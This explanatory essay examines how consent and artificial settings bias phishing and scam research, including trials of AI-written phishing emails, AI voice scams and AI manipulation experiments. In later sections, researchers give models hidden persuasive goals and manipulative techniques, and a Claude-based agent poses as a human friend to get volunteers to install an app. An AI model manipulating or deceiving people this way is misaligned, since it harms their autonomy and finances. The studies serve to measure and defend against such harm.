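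The statistical evidence is weaker than one would expect from the percentages. Schechter and colleagues scored each person by how many danger signs she ignored before first withholding her password. Role-players as a whole scored significantly worse than people using their own accounts (P = 0.037). The cleanest comparison leaves out the role-players who had read the extra paragraph about security. Of the rest, 10 of 18 (56%) entered the password despite the full-page warning, and their scores did not differ significantly from those of the own-account group (P = 0.184). The overall result therefore depends on the people whom the researchers had told to care about security, 71% of whom entered the password. With groups this small, a true gap of anything from about zero to 48 percentage points would fit the data.

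Three more people in the own-account group said they had entered their passwords at the full-page warning, but the software had no record of it, so the researchers left them out. Counting them as having entered their passwords would raise the group's rate from 36% to 44%, while counting them as not having done so would lower it to 32%.

There is other evidence for the effect, though. Schechter and colleagues cite an earlier browsing study in which Whalen and Inkpen gave participants invented login and credit card details and asked them to treat the data as their own. Because the details were not really theirs, many participants never looked for signs that a page was safe unless told to behave securely.

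Even the people using their own accounts had agreed to be in a study. In *Commentary on new usable security research*, Patrick argued that Schechter and colleagues had neglected the psychology of taking part in research, and that their results overestimate how often people ignore these security signs in real life. Schechter and colleagues acknowledged several reasons why this might be so. A university classroom feels safe, the consent form promised not to record sensitive information, and people may have felt obliged to finish the tasks for their $25, although they could have stopped and kept it. They also gave reasons why the results might instead be underestimates. People who know that someone is observing them may take more care, and a customer with a bill due today has a stronger motive to log in than a volunteer does.

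Consent also affected who took part. Three people read the form and refused to sign it because they feared exposing their banking data. They were probably more cautious than those who stayed, so their absence made bank customers look slightly more careless than they are.

### Checking study behaviour against real behaviour

The most direct way to find out how well a study reflects real life is to compare what people do in it with what the same people do outside it. This is rarely possible for fraud, but Fahl and colleagues (2013) did it for passwords, comparing those that 645 participants chose in a study with the ones they really used. They ran the study online and in a laboratory, and in each setting they gave only some participants a hint about its purpose. A substantial minority of participants did not choose passwords as they do in real life, but Fahl and colleagues still judged such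 studies useful. They cautioned that they had examined only one password system with a limited group of users.

Mazurek, Komanduri and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Password Guessability for an Entire University*, also came to a favourable view of study passwords, by comparing groups instead of individuals. They analysed the passwords that people at a university used for their main accounts. Passwords from earlier research studies with similar rules resembled these more consistently than did passwords that hackers had leaked from accounts people cared little about. The consented studies were therefore better evidence about the strength of passwords on important accounts, even though the leaked passwords were real.

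Passwords may be easy to study realistically, because most people have a habit for inventing them and can follow it in a study with little extra effort. But a phishing email works by catching people when they aren't thinking about security, and being in a study can easily make them think about it.

### Removing careless respondents

Online surveys attract people who click through at random to collect the fee, so researchers often include a trick question and discard anyone who fails it. In *Careless Participants Are Essential for Our Phishing Study*, Matsuura, Hasegawa and colleagues (2021) examined how this screening affects phishing research. They recruited 300 people from each of two websites for paid online work, Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific. Each person judged 14 emails, half of them phishing, knowing that some would be phishing but not how many.

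The researchers first classed respondents as dishonest if they had finished the survey in under three minutes or given a meaningless answer to an open question. These respondents made up 41% of the MTurk sample and 4% of the Prolific sample. Many of those on MTurk had called every email phishing. They would get a perfect score on a measure that counts only correctly identified phishing emails, which is a good reason to remove them.

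Some honest respondents don't read questions closely. One question asked whether respondents had ever attended a lecture on information literacy, gave a long definition of the term, and ended with an instruction to select the third option whatever their answer. Of the honest respondents, 19% on MTurk and 43% on Prolific failed it. All of them had passed a simpler attention check. On MTurk, honest respondents who failed the trick question differed significantly from those who passed in how accurately they judged both phishing and genuine emails. On Prolific, the difference was significant only for genuine emails.

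Matsuura and colleagues infer that the people such a question screens out are likely to be potential phishing victims. This is reasonable, since someone who misses an instruction at the end of a paragraph may also miss a misspelt web address. But the researchers did not test the inference on real phishing, and they found no definite rule for how screening changes the results. The honest MTurk respondents who failed the question even reported better security habits than those who passed.

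Attention checks might also remind the people who remain to read carefully. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025), a study of tools for checking suspicious links, left out such checks partly because they might make participants more attentive than in real life.

### Two directions of error

Warning people about phishing makes them look safer than they are, and an attention check may do the same. Removing real stakes can make them look more reckless than they are. A role-play that announces its purpose, like the one Matsuura and colleagues used, can produce both errors. The errors might cancel out and leave the measured rate correct, but the data would not show whether they had.

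The bank experiment shows why researchers cannot measure each error once and then adjust every later study by the same factor. For the full-page warning, the own-account rate divided by the role-play rate is 0.58. Every role-player entered the password when the picture was missing, so applying that factor would predict that 58% of people using their own accounts would do the same. The actual figure was 92%. The bank, the participants and the afternoon were all the same, and only the danger sign had changed. Earlier signs may have influenced responses to later ones, but then the factor would also depend on which signs came before.

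The effect of a warning also varies. Telling people about phishing had a clear effect in the experiment by Parsons and colleagues, but the paragraph about the doctor's concern for security had no measurable effect on the bank customers. Schechter and colleagues suggest that their wording may have been too subtle. A researcher also can't safely guess the size of an error from who took part, since people with formal training in information systems did worse overall in the experiment by Parsons and colleagues. Schechter and colleagues concluded that the only way to isolate the effect of role-play on a given study is to repeat the study without it. A researcher who can do that can use the results of the repeat study, which are better evidence, instead of applying a correction factor to the original ones.

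When a study has only one source of error, knowing the direction of that error is still useful. If people with real money at stake fall for a scam despite a warning, people who had no warning are probably in at least as much danger, as with the distressed survival trainees. Role-play supports the opposite inference. If only 5% of people who weren't warned about the study's purpose give away a fictional doctor's password, people with their own money at risk will probably be at least as careful.

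### When comparisons survive

Researchers often defend artificial studies by saying they only want to know which of two things works better. Schechter and colleagues agree that a role-play study can still show which security mechanism is more effective if every group plays the same role and only the mechanism differs.

The defence requires the bias to affect all groups equally, which could mean by the same proportion or by the same number of percentage points. Suppose that 20% of people who don't know about the study click on one email and 10% click on another, and that knowing about the study halves both rates. The rates among volunteers are then 10% and 5%. The first email is still twice as effective, but the difference has shrunk from ten percentage points to five. An estimate of how many more victims the first email would have, based on that difference, would be half the true number.

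Bias can sometimes prevent a study from detecting a difference. All 35 role-players entered the doctor's password when the picture was missing. If Schechter and colleagues had used only role-play to compare this picture with a slightly better one, they could not have detected an improvement unless it was large enough to stop some people who had nothing to lose from entering the password.

A treatment may also reveal a study's purpose only to the participants who receive it. In *URL Inspection Tasks*, participants outside the control group saw a protective tool when they clicked on a link. The researchers point out that these participants might have guessed that the study was about spotting phishing links and so rejected more genuine ones. The control group got no such hint, so random assignment could not balance the hint's effect across groups.

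The most serious problem is that knowing about a study can reverse a ranking. This invented example compares an email that relies on panic with one that holds up under careful reading.

| Invented email | Clicks among people caught off guard | Clicks among people expecting phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent warning from a misspelt bank address | 40% | 10% |
| Calm message from a plausible address | 30% | 25% |

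In a study of informed volunteers, the calm message would appear more dangerous, but in real inboxes it would be less dangerous. This is plausible because informed participants in the experiment by Parsons and colleagues took longer over their decisions, and extra time helps most with emails whose faults are easy to see. Performance also differed greatly between categories of email, such as different types of sender, so a comparison based on one or two emails is especially unreliable.

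Hu and Wang (2018), in *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks*, tested the small warning signs that some email services show when they cannot verify a sender, such as Gmail's red question mark. They used a role-play first, then a realistic phishing test on people who weren't expecting it. The signs reduced risky behaviour in both, but by less in the realistic test. A company relying on the role-play would have been right to add the signs but would have overestimated how much protection they gave.

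The record for anti-phishing training is more mixed. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) lists many experiments, with between 20 and 442 participants, in which training improved performance. Kumaraguru and colleagues (2008), in *Lessons From a Real World Evaluation of Anti Phishing Training*, found that their laboratory results also held among employees of a Portuguese company. But Abdrabou and colleagues cite a later study by Lain and colleagues in which employees who received training after falling for simulated phishing did not become more resistant. Training may be particularly hard to assess in a laboratory, because people who have just been taught about phishing can guess the purpose of the next emails.

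A ranking is also more reliable when the difference behind it is large. The ranking in the campus phishing study would be wrong only if the volunteers' knowledge or expectations had created the whole 42-point gap between the AI-written emails and the generic one. A gap of three or four points between two AI models' emails could easily disappear or reverse if the recipients didn't know about the study.

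## AI-written phishing tested on volunteers and on unsuspecting employees

In the experiment on American campuses, volunteers clicked on AI-written phishing emails as often as on a human expert's email. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, reports a much larger trial that targeted 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, who had not volunteered. About 10% of the employees who received a personalised email from an AI clicked on its link, compared with 24% for personalised emails from a human researcher. The AI's click rate was roughly a fifth of its rate among the American volunteers.

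The difference may not be due to consent, because the two trials also used different AI models, emails and kinds of people. The employees, who were not asked for consent, had also received a clearer warning about phishing than the volunteers had.

Two other recent trials help interpret the gap. Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, surveyed 4,100 US adults about scam phone calls. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, sent simulated phishing emails to 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. The table lists these with the Braunschweig trial and the two trials on volunteers.

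| Trial | What people knew beforehand | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 campus volunteers (Heiding and colleagues) | They would receive targeted marketing emails | Pressing the link | 12% to 56% |
| 108 senior volunteers (Heiding and Lermen) | They had joined a behavioural study on emails | Pressing a link in any of one to three emails | 11% |
| 4,100 survey participants (voice phishing) | They were judging a recording or transcript in a survey | Answering that they would comply, or were unsure | 16.5% |
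| 7,741 university employees (Czybik and colleagues) | A phishing exercise would take place in the coming weeks | Pressing the link | 3.7% to 24.2% |
| 12,511 company employees (Rozema and Davis) | Phishing simulations were a condition of their employment | Pressing the link | 7.0% to 15.0% |

### Volunteers who agreed to receive emails

The campus volunteers gave their affiliation and main field of work when they signed up, and the AI tool used these answers to find the right person online, even when the name was common. Heiding and colleagues judged the tool's information accurate and useful for 88% of the volunteers. A criminal with only a list of email addresses might have done worse.

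Recruitment may also have affected who received the emails. The volunteers had responded to flyers and mailing lists inviting them to take part in research. The human expert's email invited them to apply for work on research projects, and the paper's example of an AI-written email invites its target to collaborate on research. People who answer one such invitation are probably more likely than average to answer another. If Heiding and colleagues had sent the same emails to every student on those campuses, they would also have reached students who ignored the flyers.

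The comparison between the AI and the human expert was also uneven. The AI wrote each person a separate email based on a profile of their projects, interests and colleagues, while everyone in the human expert's group received the same general invitation. The tie at 54% therefore does not show how the AI would compare with an expert who researched each target individually. Heiding and colleagues did write profiles and emails by hand for four people, at about 34 minutes each, but they did so to measure how long it took.

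For the trial on seniors, Heiding and Lermen recruited volunteers from a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. Each of the 108 people received between one and three emails, and 12 of them clicked, which gives the reported rate of 11%. Those 12 clicks came from 268 emails, so the rate per email was 4.5%. The campus volunteers and the Braunschweig employees each received a single phishing email, so 4.5% is the fairer figure to compare with theirs.

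The trial is weak evidence about which chatbot writes the most dangerous emails because it produced so few clicks. Emails from Meta's model got 8 clicks out of 91, Grok's got 3 out of 83 and Claude's got 1 out of 22. DeepSeek's 40 emails and GPT's 33 got none. These results don't reliably rank the chatbots, because no clicks in 33 emails is compatible with a true click rate of up to about 10%, which is higher than the 9% observed for Meta. According to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, Heiding limited the test to five chatbots because the pool of volunteers was small, but that still left too few emails per chatbot for a useful comparison.

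What the emails offered also affects what a click shows. When given a prompt stating that the goal was to scam people for money, Meta's model wrote an email promising free coffee at a charity event. Clicking to find out about free coffee does not show that a senior would send anyone her savings.

### Asking people what they would do

Participants in the voice-phishing survey heard a recording or read a transcript of a scam call instead of receiving one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of 37 versions, which varied the scam, the voice and the format. The scams involved a problem with a MasterCard account, a request for a donation and a sister in distress, among others. Some versions used a human voice and others used one of six AI voice systems.

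This study defined success generously. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the researchers' summary of their findings, counts both "yes" and "unsure" answers as compliance, so the overall 16.5% is the share of people who would or might comply. Someone who answers "unsure" might pay a real caller, or might hang up and check the story. The highest rate, 36.1%, was for the sister in distress with an AI-cloned voice. If the 37 groups were about the same size, roughly 110 people heard that version, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 45%.

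Even a firm "yes" on a survey is only the respondent's prediction about herself, and it could be wrong in either direction. She does not feel the panic of hearing that her sister is in trouble, and no caller is urging her to hurry, so she is probably more careful than she would be on the phone. But she also does not have to find her bank card, explain a large transfer to her bank or watch the money leave her account, and any of these could make a real target stop.

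The comparison between scams is stronger evidence because participants were randomly assigned the scam they heard. The odds of a "yes" or "unsure" answer were 5.3 times as high for the call in the sister's cloned voice as for the MasterCard call. The survey setting could create a gap that large only if it affected answers to the two scams very differently. Panic might do that, but it would presumably make the sister's call more effective in real life.

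The most effective scam in the survey involved a family emergency. Rozema and Davis excluded such scams from their simulated phishing because the emails could have caused employees serious distress, so their field data don't include any.

The survey's rates are harder to defend as forecasts of crime. The researchers estimated that human callers at US wages would lose $27 an hour on voice phishing, while the better AI systems would earn between $1 and $3 an hour. Profits that small could vanish if a modest share of the "unsure" group refused to pay. *Engineered Persuasion*, whose participants also knew that the phishing was simulated, makes no such forecast. It uses their judgements to compare emails containing four levels of workplace detail, and states that the study was not designed to estimate how often such phishing would succeed in practice.

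### A field experiment that was partly a simulation

TU Braunschweig's security office regularly tests its staff with simulated phishing, and Czybik and colleagues built their trial into one of these exercises. A week before the first phishing email, staff received a message that announced the exercise without giving its dates and linked to training materials. It told them to delete suspicious emails without clicking any links in them, even if they thought an email was part of the exercise. The phishing emails arrived over two weeks, and a week after the last one, staff learned that the exercise had ended.

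The researchers did not ask the employees for consent, and nobody could withdraw, partly because the university required anonymous click data. In this respect the trial resembled a real attack more closely than the campus experiment did.

The employee test was less realistic in another respect, because the employees, who had not agreed to take part, were expecting phishing. The campus volunteers had agreed to take part but were expecting marketing. The group that had not consented therefore had more reason to be suspicious, although people often assume that consent makes participants more suspicious. *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, even describes the employees as knowing that they were in a study. The paper describes only an announcement of phishing training, but that would have been enough to make them wary.

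In an earlier field experiment by Baillon and others, people clicked more often if nobody had warned them. Czybik and colleagues cite this result and conclude that their own click rates are probably a lower bound. Warning their participants probably did reduce the rates, but other features of the trial may have raised them.

One such feature was the spam filter. The university put the sending server on a list of approved senders so that no email would be blocked. When the researchers ran their emails through the filter, it flagged only 1 of 3,949, so the approval probably made little difference at first. But a real campaign might have been detected later, because the AI chose from only 12 invented senders. The researchers acknowledge that the repeated names could have given the university's filter a reliable way to recognise the emails.

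The attack also ended at the click, which turned the trial from a field experiment into a simulation. The link opened a page that explained the email was a harmless training exercise and gave some advice on recognising phishing, and nobody was asked for a password.

### Comparing the click rates

The next table gives the number of clicks for each kind of email and a 95% confidence interval for the click rate, calculated by Wilson's method. The interval is the range of true click rates reasonably compatible with the result, given the group's size. For the campus trial, the counts are one set that reproduces the published percentages and adds up to 101 people. Other such sets would move the intervals by a percentage point or two.

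| Email | Clicks | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus: generic | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Campus: human expert | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| Campus: AI | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| Campus: AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |
| Braunschweig: generic, human | 79 of 1,918 | 4.1% | 3.3% to 5.1% |
| Braunschweig: generic, AI | 65 of 1,735 | 3.7% | 3.0% to 4.7% |
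| Braunschweig: personalised, human | 24 of 99 | 24.2% | 17% to 34% |
| Braunschweig: personalised, AI | 330 of 3,177 | 10.4% | 9.4% to 11.5% |

Chance variation in small samples can't explain the fivefold difference between the AI's click rates. Even the bottom of the campus interval, 35%, is about three times the top of the Braunschweig interval.

The change in ranking is much less certain. In Braunschweig, the human researcher beat the AI by 14 percentage points, and the data are compatible with a lead of 6 to 23 points. On the campuses, the AI and the human expert tied, but each group had about 25 people, so the true difference could have been as much as 26 points in either direction. That range includes a 14-point lead for the human, so the tie doesn't show that the AI was as good as the expert.

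The conflict looks sharper when the click rates are compared as ratios. The campus data suggest that the AI's rate was between 0.6 and 1.7 times the expert's, while the Braunschweig data suggest 0.3 to 0.6 times, so the ranges barely touch. Neither scale is correct in general, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on the claim that the two trials disagree about the ranking.

The intervals account for the chance that a different group of recipients would have clicked more or less, but not for the chance that a different human would have written better or worse emails. A single senior researcher wrote all 100 personalised emails in Braunschweig, and everyone in the campus expert group received the same text. Both trials therefore compared AI with particular human-written emails, and it would take many more writers to learn how AI compares with human experts in general.

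#### Two problems with the denominators

Czybik and colleagues reported a click rate of 10.0% for the AI's personalised emails, whereas the table gives 10.4%. The 330 clicks are 10.0% of the 3,310 emails sent and 10.4% of the 3,177 delivered. The researchers state that their click rates are based on delivered emails, which is true of the other three rates. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

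The comparison between personalised and generic emails has a larger problem, because the size of the effect depends on which emails are compared. The paper reports that personalisation increased the click rate by a factor of 2.74, which matches the rate for all personalised emails, including the human researcher's, divided by the rate for all generic ones. BIFOLD's press release gives a factor of 2.4 for the AI's emails, which is about the result of comparing them only with the human-written generic email.

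Both figures compare different kinds of employees. Only the 4,010 employees about whom the researchers found public information could receive a personalised email. Most of the generic emails went to the other 3,731, who may have differed in their jobs or in how often they read their email. However, the researchers also randomly chose 600 people with public information to receive generic emails. Of the 547 that arrived, 32 (5.9%) got a click. The AI's personalised emails were 1.8 times as likely to get a click as these, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.5.

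That is still a clear benefit from personalisation, and the campus trial found one too. The campus AI's click rate was 42 points higher than the generic email's, with an interval from 17 to 61 points. The 101 volunteers were enough to identify the direction of the effect, which researchers in Braunschweig confirmed with thousands of employees, but not to establish its size. On the campuses, the AI's rate was more than four times that of the generic email, which was also a different sort of message, loosely based on spam from the campus researchers' inboxes.

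### Why consent cannot be isolated as the cause

The Braunschweig study used weaker AI than the campus study. Heiding and colleagues wrote their emails with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading commercial model at the time. Czybik and colleagues used small open models run on their own hardware, partly to protect the employees' data and partly because a careful criminal might do the same. In a small test with people who had consented, ChatGPT produced better profiles than their local models.

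The human in Braunschweig had a fairer chance than the campus expert, spending five minutes reading about each target on up to five websites and two minutes writing an individual email. The AI was weaker and the human better informed, so we would expect the human to do better whether or not the recipients had consented.

Other trials make consent look even less likely to explain the ranking. Czybik and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Heiding and others tested emails from GPT-4 on 112 participants. The AI's emails reached click rates of up to 44%, while emails that people wrote using psychological techniques reached up to 79%. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models (2024)* describes a field test on about 9,000 employees of a large public university, in which, according to Czybik and colleagues, AI-written emails could match those of humans. The generic emails in Braunschweig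 also performed about equally, at 3.7% for the AI and 4.1% for the human. Human-written emails have thus done much better than AI-written ones among recruited participants, but only about as well among employees at work.

The fivefold difference in absolute rates is harder to explain. Consent could plausibly have contributed to it, because the volunteers were expecting emails from a study they had chosen to join and had been promised a gift card or a donation, while the employees were doing their normal work and had recently been told to delete anything suspicious. But the emails and the recipients also differed, and either difference can change click rates considerably even when consent stays the same.

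Rozema and Davis measured the effect of the email itself. They took 19 templates from a training company's library, and members of the firm's security staff rated how difficult each one was to recognise as phishing, using a scale from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. On this scale, an email is difficult if it has few visible faults, such as spelling mistakes or odd web addresses, and its subject fits the recipient's normal work. Each employee then received one randomly chosen email.

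| Difficulty | Emails | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5,721 | 7.0% |
| Medium | 2,279 | 8.7% |
| Hard | 4,511 | 15.0% |

Employees clicked on the hard emails more than twice as often as the easy ones, although they all worked at the same company and had received the same notice about simulations. Prior training did not significantly affect how often they clicked. Rozema and Davis point out that a company could reach a target click rate of, say, 2% by choosing easy emails, without making its employees any safer. A developer testing a model could make it look harmless or alarming in the same way.

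The recipients matter about as much. At the university in Braunschweig, 12.7% of people with the least public information about them clicked on the AI's personalised email, compared with 6.3% of those with the most. Czybik and colleagues had expected richer profiles to produce more convincing emails. They suggest that their models handled long profiles badly, paraphrasing the details until the emails became vague.

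If these two factors were independent and worked in the same direction, together they would change a click rate by a factor of about 4.3 (roughly 2.1 × 2.0). Ordinary differences between emails and between people could therefore produce a gap nearly as large as the one observed between the campuses and Braunschweig, though this calculation doesn't estimate their actual effect there. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (Braun, 2025) analysed 96 phishing campaigns in 36 organisations and found that results from one or two organisations do not generalise, which is another reason for caution when comparing institutions.

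To isolate the effect of consent, researchers would need to send the same emails in the same weeks to people from one population, after asking a random half of them to join a study. Some of those asked would refuse, and they may be the most careful people, so the researchers would also have to separate the effect of losing them from the effect of knowing about the study. None of the trials described here did this, so the fivefold gap cannot be used to correct the results of other tests on volunteers.

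### From a click to a loss

All the email trials measure nothing after the click, and some recorded clicks may not come from a person. Rozema and Davis warn that security software and browser extensions can open links automatically to check them, which the tracking system may record as a click. A few such errors matter little in a trial with thousands of recipients, but the seniors' trial recorded only 12 clicks. If three of those were false, the true rate was 8% rather than the reported 11%.

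After someone clicks a real phishing link, the attacker usually needs them to do something else, such as enter a password, install a program or send money. Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) measured such a step in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*. Without asking for consent, they placed automated calls to the work phones of 3,000 university staff, in most cases claiming to be from the tax authority. People who stayed on the line heard a request for the last four digits of their Social Security number. To protect recipients, the researchers recorded only whether someone had pressed any digit, not which one. This went further than measuring clicks, but the researchers could not tell who had entered their real number and who had typed 1234 to annoy the scammer. They asked afterwards whether people had found the call convincing, which helps only for those who stayed to answer.

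Other people may also intervene before any harm occurs. At Rozema and Davis's company, half of the employees who reported a phishing email did so within 21 minutes after it was sent. For 9 of the 17 templates that received both reports and clicks, the first report came before the first click, typically by about half an hour. A security team that acted quickly on such a report could remove the email from every other inbox. Clicks after that point would count in a simulation but might never happen in a real attack.

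A stolen password may not be enough to enter an account protected by a second check, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. A bank may also stop or refund a payment.

A rough calculation shows how much click rates can differ from loss rates. Someone who receives one scam attempt a day receives about 3,650 in ten years. At Braunschweig's 10.4% click rate, she would click on about 380 of them. If each click had even a 1% chance of costing her money, she would expect to lose money almost four times in the decade, and almost everyone in her position would lose money at least once. In a June 2026 poll reported in AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), 17% of US adults said they had been scammed into giving away money, and a quarter said they had been scammed into giving personal information.

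The comparison understates how well carefully written phishing emails work. The poll asked about attempts that people suspected were scams, so it left out the most convincing ones. Many of the attempts it included were crude messages that people at a university would be unlikely to click on. Some victims also don't realise they have been scammed, or don't admit it. Still, the calculation shows that a click rate from one carefully written email cannot be multiplied by the number of scams people receive to estimate how many succeed.

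For an organisation, the relation between clicks and harm is different again, because a single stolen password can sometimes let an attacker into the whole network. Suppose that 1,000 employees each receive a phishing email, that they act independently, and that 1% of clicks (an invented figure) lead to a break-in. The chance of at least one break-in is then 33% at a click rate of 4% and 65% at a click rate of 10.4%. With 10,000 employees, the chance is already 98% at the lower click rate, so an AI that more than doubled the number of clicks would barely increase it. The additional clicks could still matter a great deal to the people who made them, if the attacker was after the employees' own savings.

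## Experiments on AI manipulation and scams with consenting participants

A phishing email succeeds or fails with a single click, but other scams work through conversation, where the scammer can win someone's trust and answer their objections. In three recent sets of experiments, researchers instructed AI systems to influence people who had agreed to take part. They asked participants to give up part of a bonus, install an app or say what they would post online, but made sure that nobody could lose much.

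### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm comes from the attempt to get round a person's reasoning, which the study counts as harmful whether or not it works. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that goes against their interests. For example, a salesman who invents a deadline to frighten a customer causes process harm even if she buys nothing, and also causes outcome harm if she buys something she would have been better off without.

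The distinction between process harm and outcome harm matters for consented tests because researchers can observe only process harm directly. Process harm depends on what the model writes, and the model writes similar things whether the reader could lose a dollar or a house. Outcome harm depends on what happens to the reader afterwards, so an ethical experiment can only approximate it.

The EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI practices only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately measured outcomes short of significant harm, mainly because they considered causing real harm in an experiment indefensible. They also wanted to detect milder harms, and argued that small harms to many individuals can add up to a large one for society. Their participants had a financial reason to choose carefully, but the researchers wrote that "there is no real-world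 harm".

### Invented charities, funds and supplements

The researchers recruited 10,101 people from crowd-working platforms, with 3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Each person rated their initial view on one topic in public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of flip cards, while the others chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges.

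The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in every chat, such as persuading the participant to oppose a policy. Under "explicit steering", they also told it to use particular manipulative techniques. Under "non-explicit steering", they didn't mention those techniques and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. The flip cards were also one-sided, so the study compares one-sided AI conversation with one-sided text.

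After giving a final view, participants had a chance to act on it:

- In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate some of a $3 bonus to a campaigning charity.
- In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and invest a further $1 bonus in the strategy they had chosen.
- In the health studies, they chose between two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. They could then ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial pack.

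The charities, funds and supplements did not exist. To stop people from looking up the charities, the researchers did not let them leave the browser window. In this respect they had less protection than real targets, who can search for a charity before giving it money, though volunteers usually have more. At the end, participants watched a video explaining the deception and had to take a quiz on it.

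### Changing minds and spending money

The table's percentages come from the study's published counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who initially opposed the view that the cards or the model promoted.

| Outcome | Flip cards | AI, non-explicit steering | AI, explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
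| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial pack | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI had its largest effects in finance, where both versions changed more minds and led to more investing than the flip cards did. In policy, both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but the difference in donations was not statistically significant. In health, only the explicitly steered AI changed more minds than the cards, and neither version had a clear effect on spending.

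*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, highlights that the AI was least effective on health, but this ranking depends heavily on how well the flip cards did. Among people who already leaned the way the explicitly steered AI was pushing, 59% moved much further in that direction in health, compared with 49% in finance. The flip cards achieved 58% in health and only 17% in finance, so they were much harder to beat in health. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the health cards were presented as focus-group reviews, which may have appealed to people more than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. They also suggest that safety training made the model less engaging on health, where participants rated it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable.

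To measure process harm, the researchers used another language model to check every AI response in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The exact rates depend on what that model counted as a cue. Its labels matched those of experts on 95% of clear examples, but matched those of human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult cases. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated users, the rates rose to 64.5% and 22.3%.

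Explicit steering more than tripled the number of responses containing manipulative cues, but it was not detectably more persuasive on policy. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely than others to persuade the participant. The model may have used these appeals when someone was already resisting, so this doesn't prove that they reduce persuasion. Still, a developer could not have predicted the outcomes by counting the cues.

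In the harm chain, the cue rates measure whether the model performs the act, and the changes in belief and spending measure whether the target gives in. Neither measures how severe the harm is. The cue rates apply only to a model with a hidden goal, so the 8.8% does not show how often Gemini manipulates people who ask it for help with an essay.

It is also doubtful that the finance outcome was harmful. The researchers had the model promote the safe fund to some people and the risky fund to others, and counted how many invested their bonus in their own strategy, whichever fund it favoured. Under the stated terms, the $1 bonus would double if the strategy grew by more than 5%, halve if it fell by more than 5% and otherwise stay the same. Investing was a good bet unless such a fall was more than twice as likely as such a rise. The share of participants who invested was ten percentage points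 higher with explicit steering than with the flip cards, so even if every extra investor had lost, the average loss would have been about five cents per participant. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it cannot separate the effect of manipulation from that of ordinary argument.

Google DeepMind uses tests of this kind when it decides whether to release a model. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the model manipulated people more effectively than non-AI material did, but not significantly more than earlier models. The model stayed below the company's alert threshold, and the company judged it acceptable to deploy. The comparison with earlier models is the stronger part of this argument, since an artificial setting usually distorts comparisons less than rates. However, the framework is about severe harm, and a test in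 which participants could spend at most a few dollars gives little guidance on where to set a threshold for such harm. King describes the materials as a toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world", then notes that behaviour in the lab does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

### A week of friendship and a request to install an app

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal befriends someone online over weeks or months and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment platform. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) simulated the friendship with volunteers, most of them from a university community. Thirty-two enrolled and 22 finished.

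The researchers told the volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person from the researchers' university who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their job. The other was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The volunteers did not know that either partner was an AI. The researchers gave the agent a life story and added typing errors and delays to its messages. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' own playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. On the fourth day, for example, the AI claimed to have a fever, which drew sympathy.

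On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a phone app and try it out. The AI recommended a little-known productivity app, while the human partners recommended a puzzle app. Both apps were harmless, and the request involved no money. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers, and the human partners persuaded 18%.

These percentages correspond to about 10 and 4 people. The true rates could plausibly be from 27% to 65% for the AI and from 7% to 39% for the humans. Because every volunteer had both partners, the right test is based on those who agreed to one request and refused the other. With these counts, the difference is significant at the usual 5% level only if all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The trust ratings are firmer evidence. Volunteers trusted the AI more (P = 0.007) and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages.

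The two requests also differed in ways unrelated to who made them. Some people want a productivity app but not a puzzle. The AI had first mentioned its app two days earlier, as something it was helping a friend improve. The human partners were university staff fitting the chats into a working day, whereas a real scammer may have months of practice and work under threat of violence. Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers would probably have done better than their human partners.

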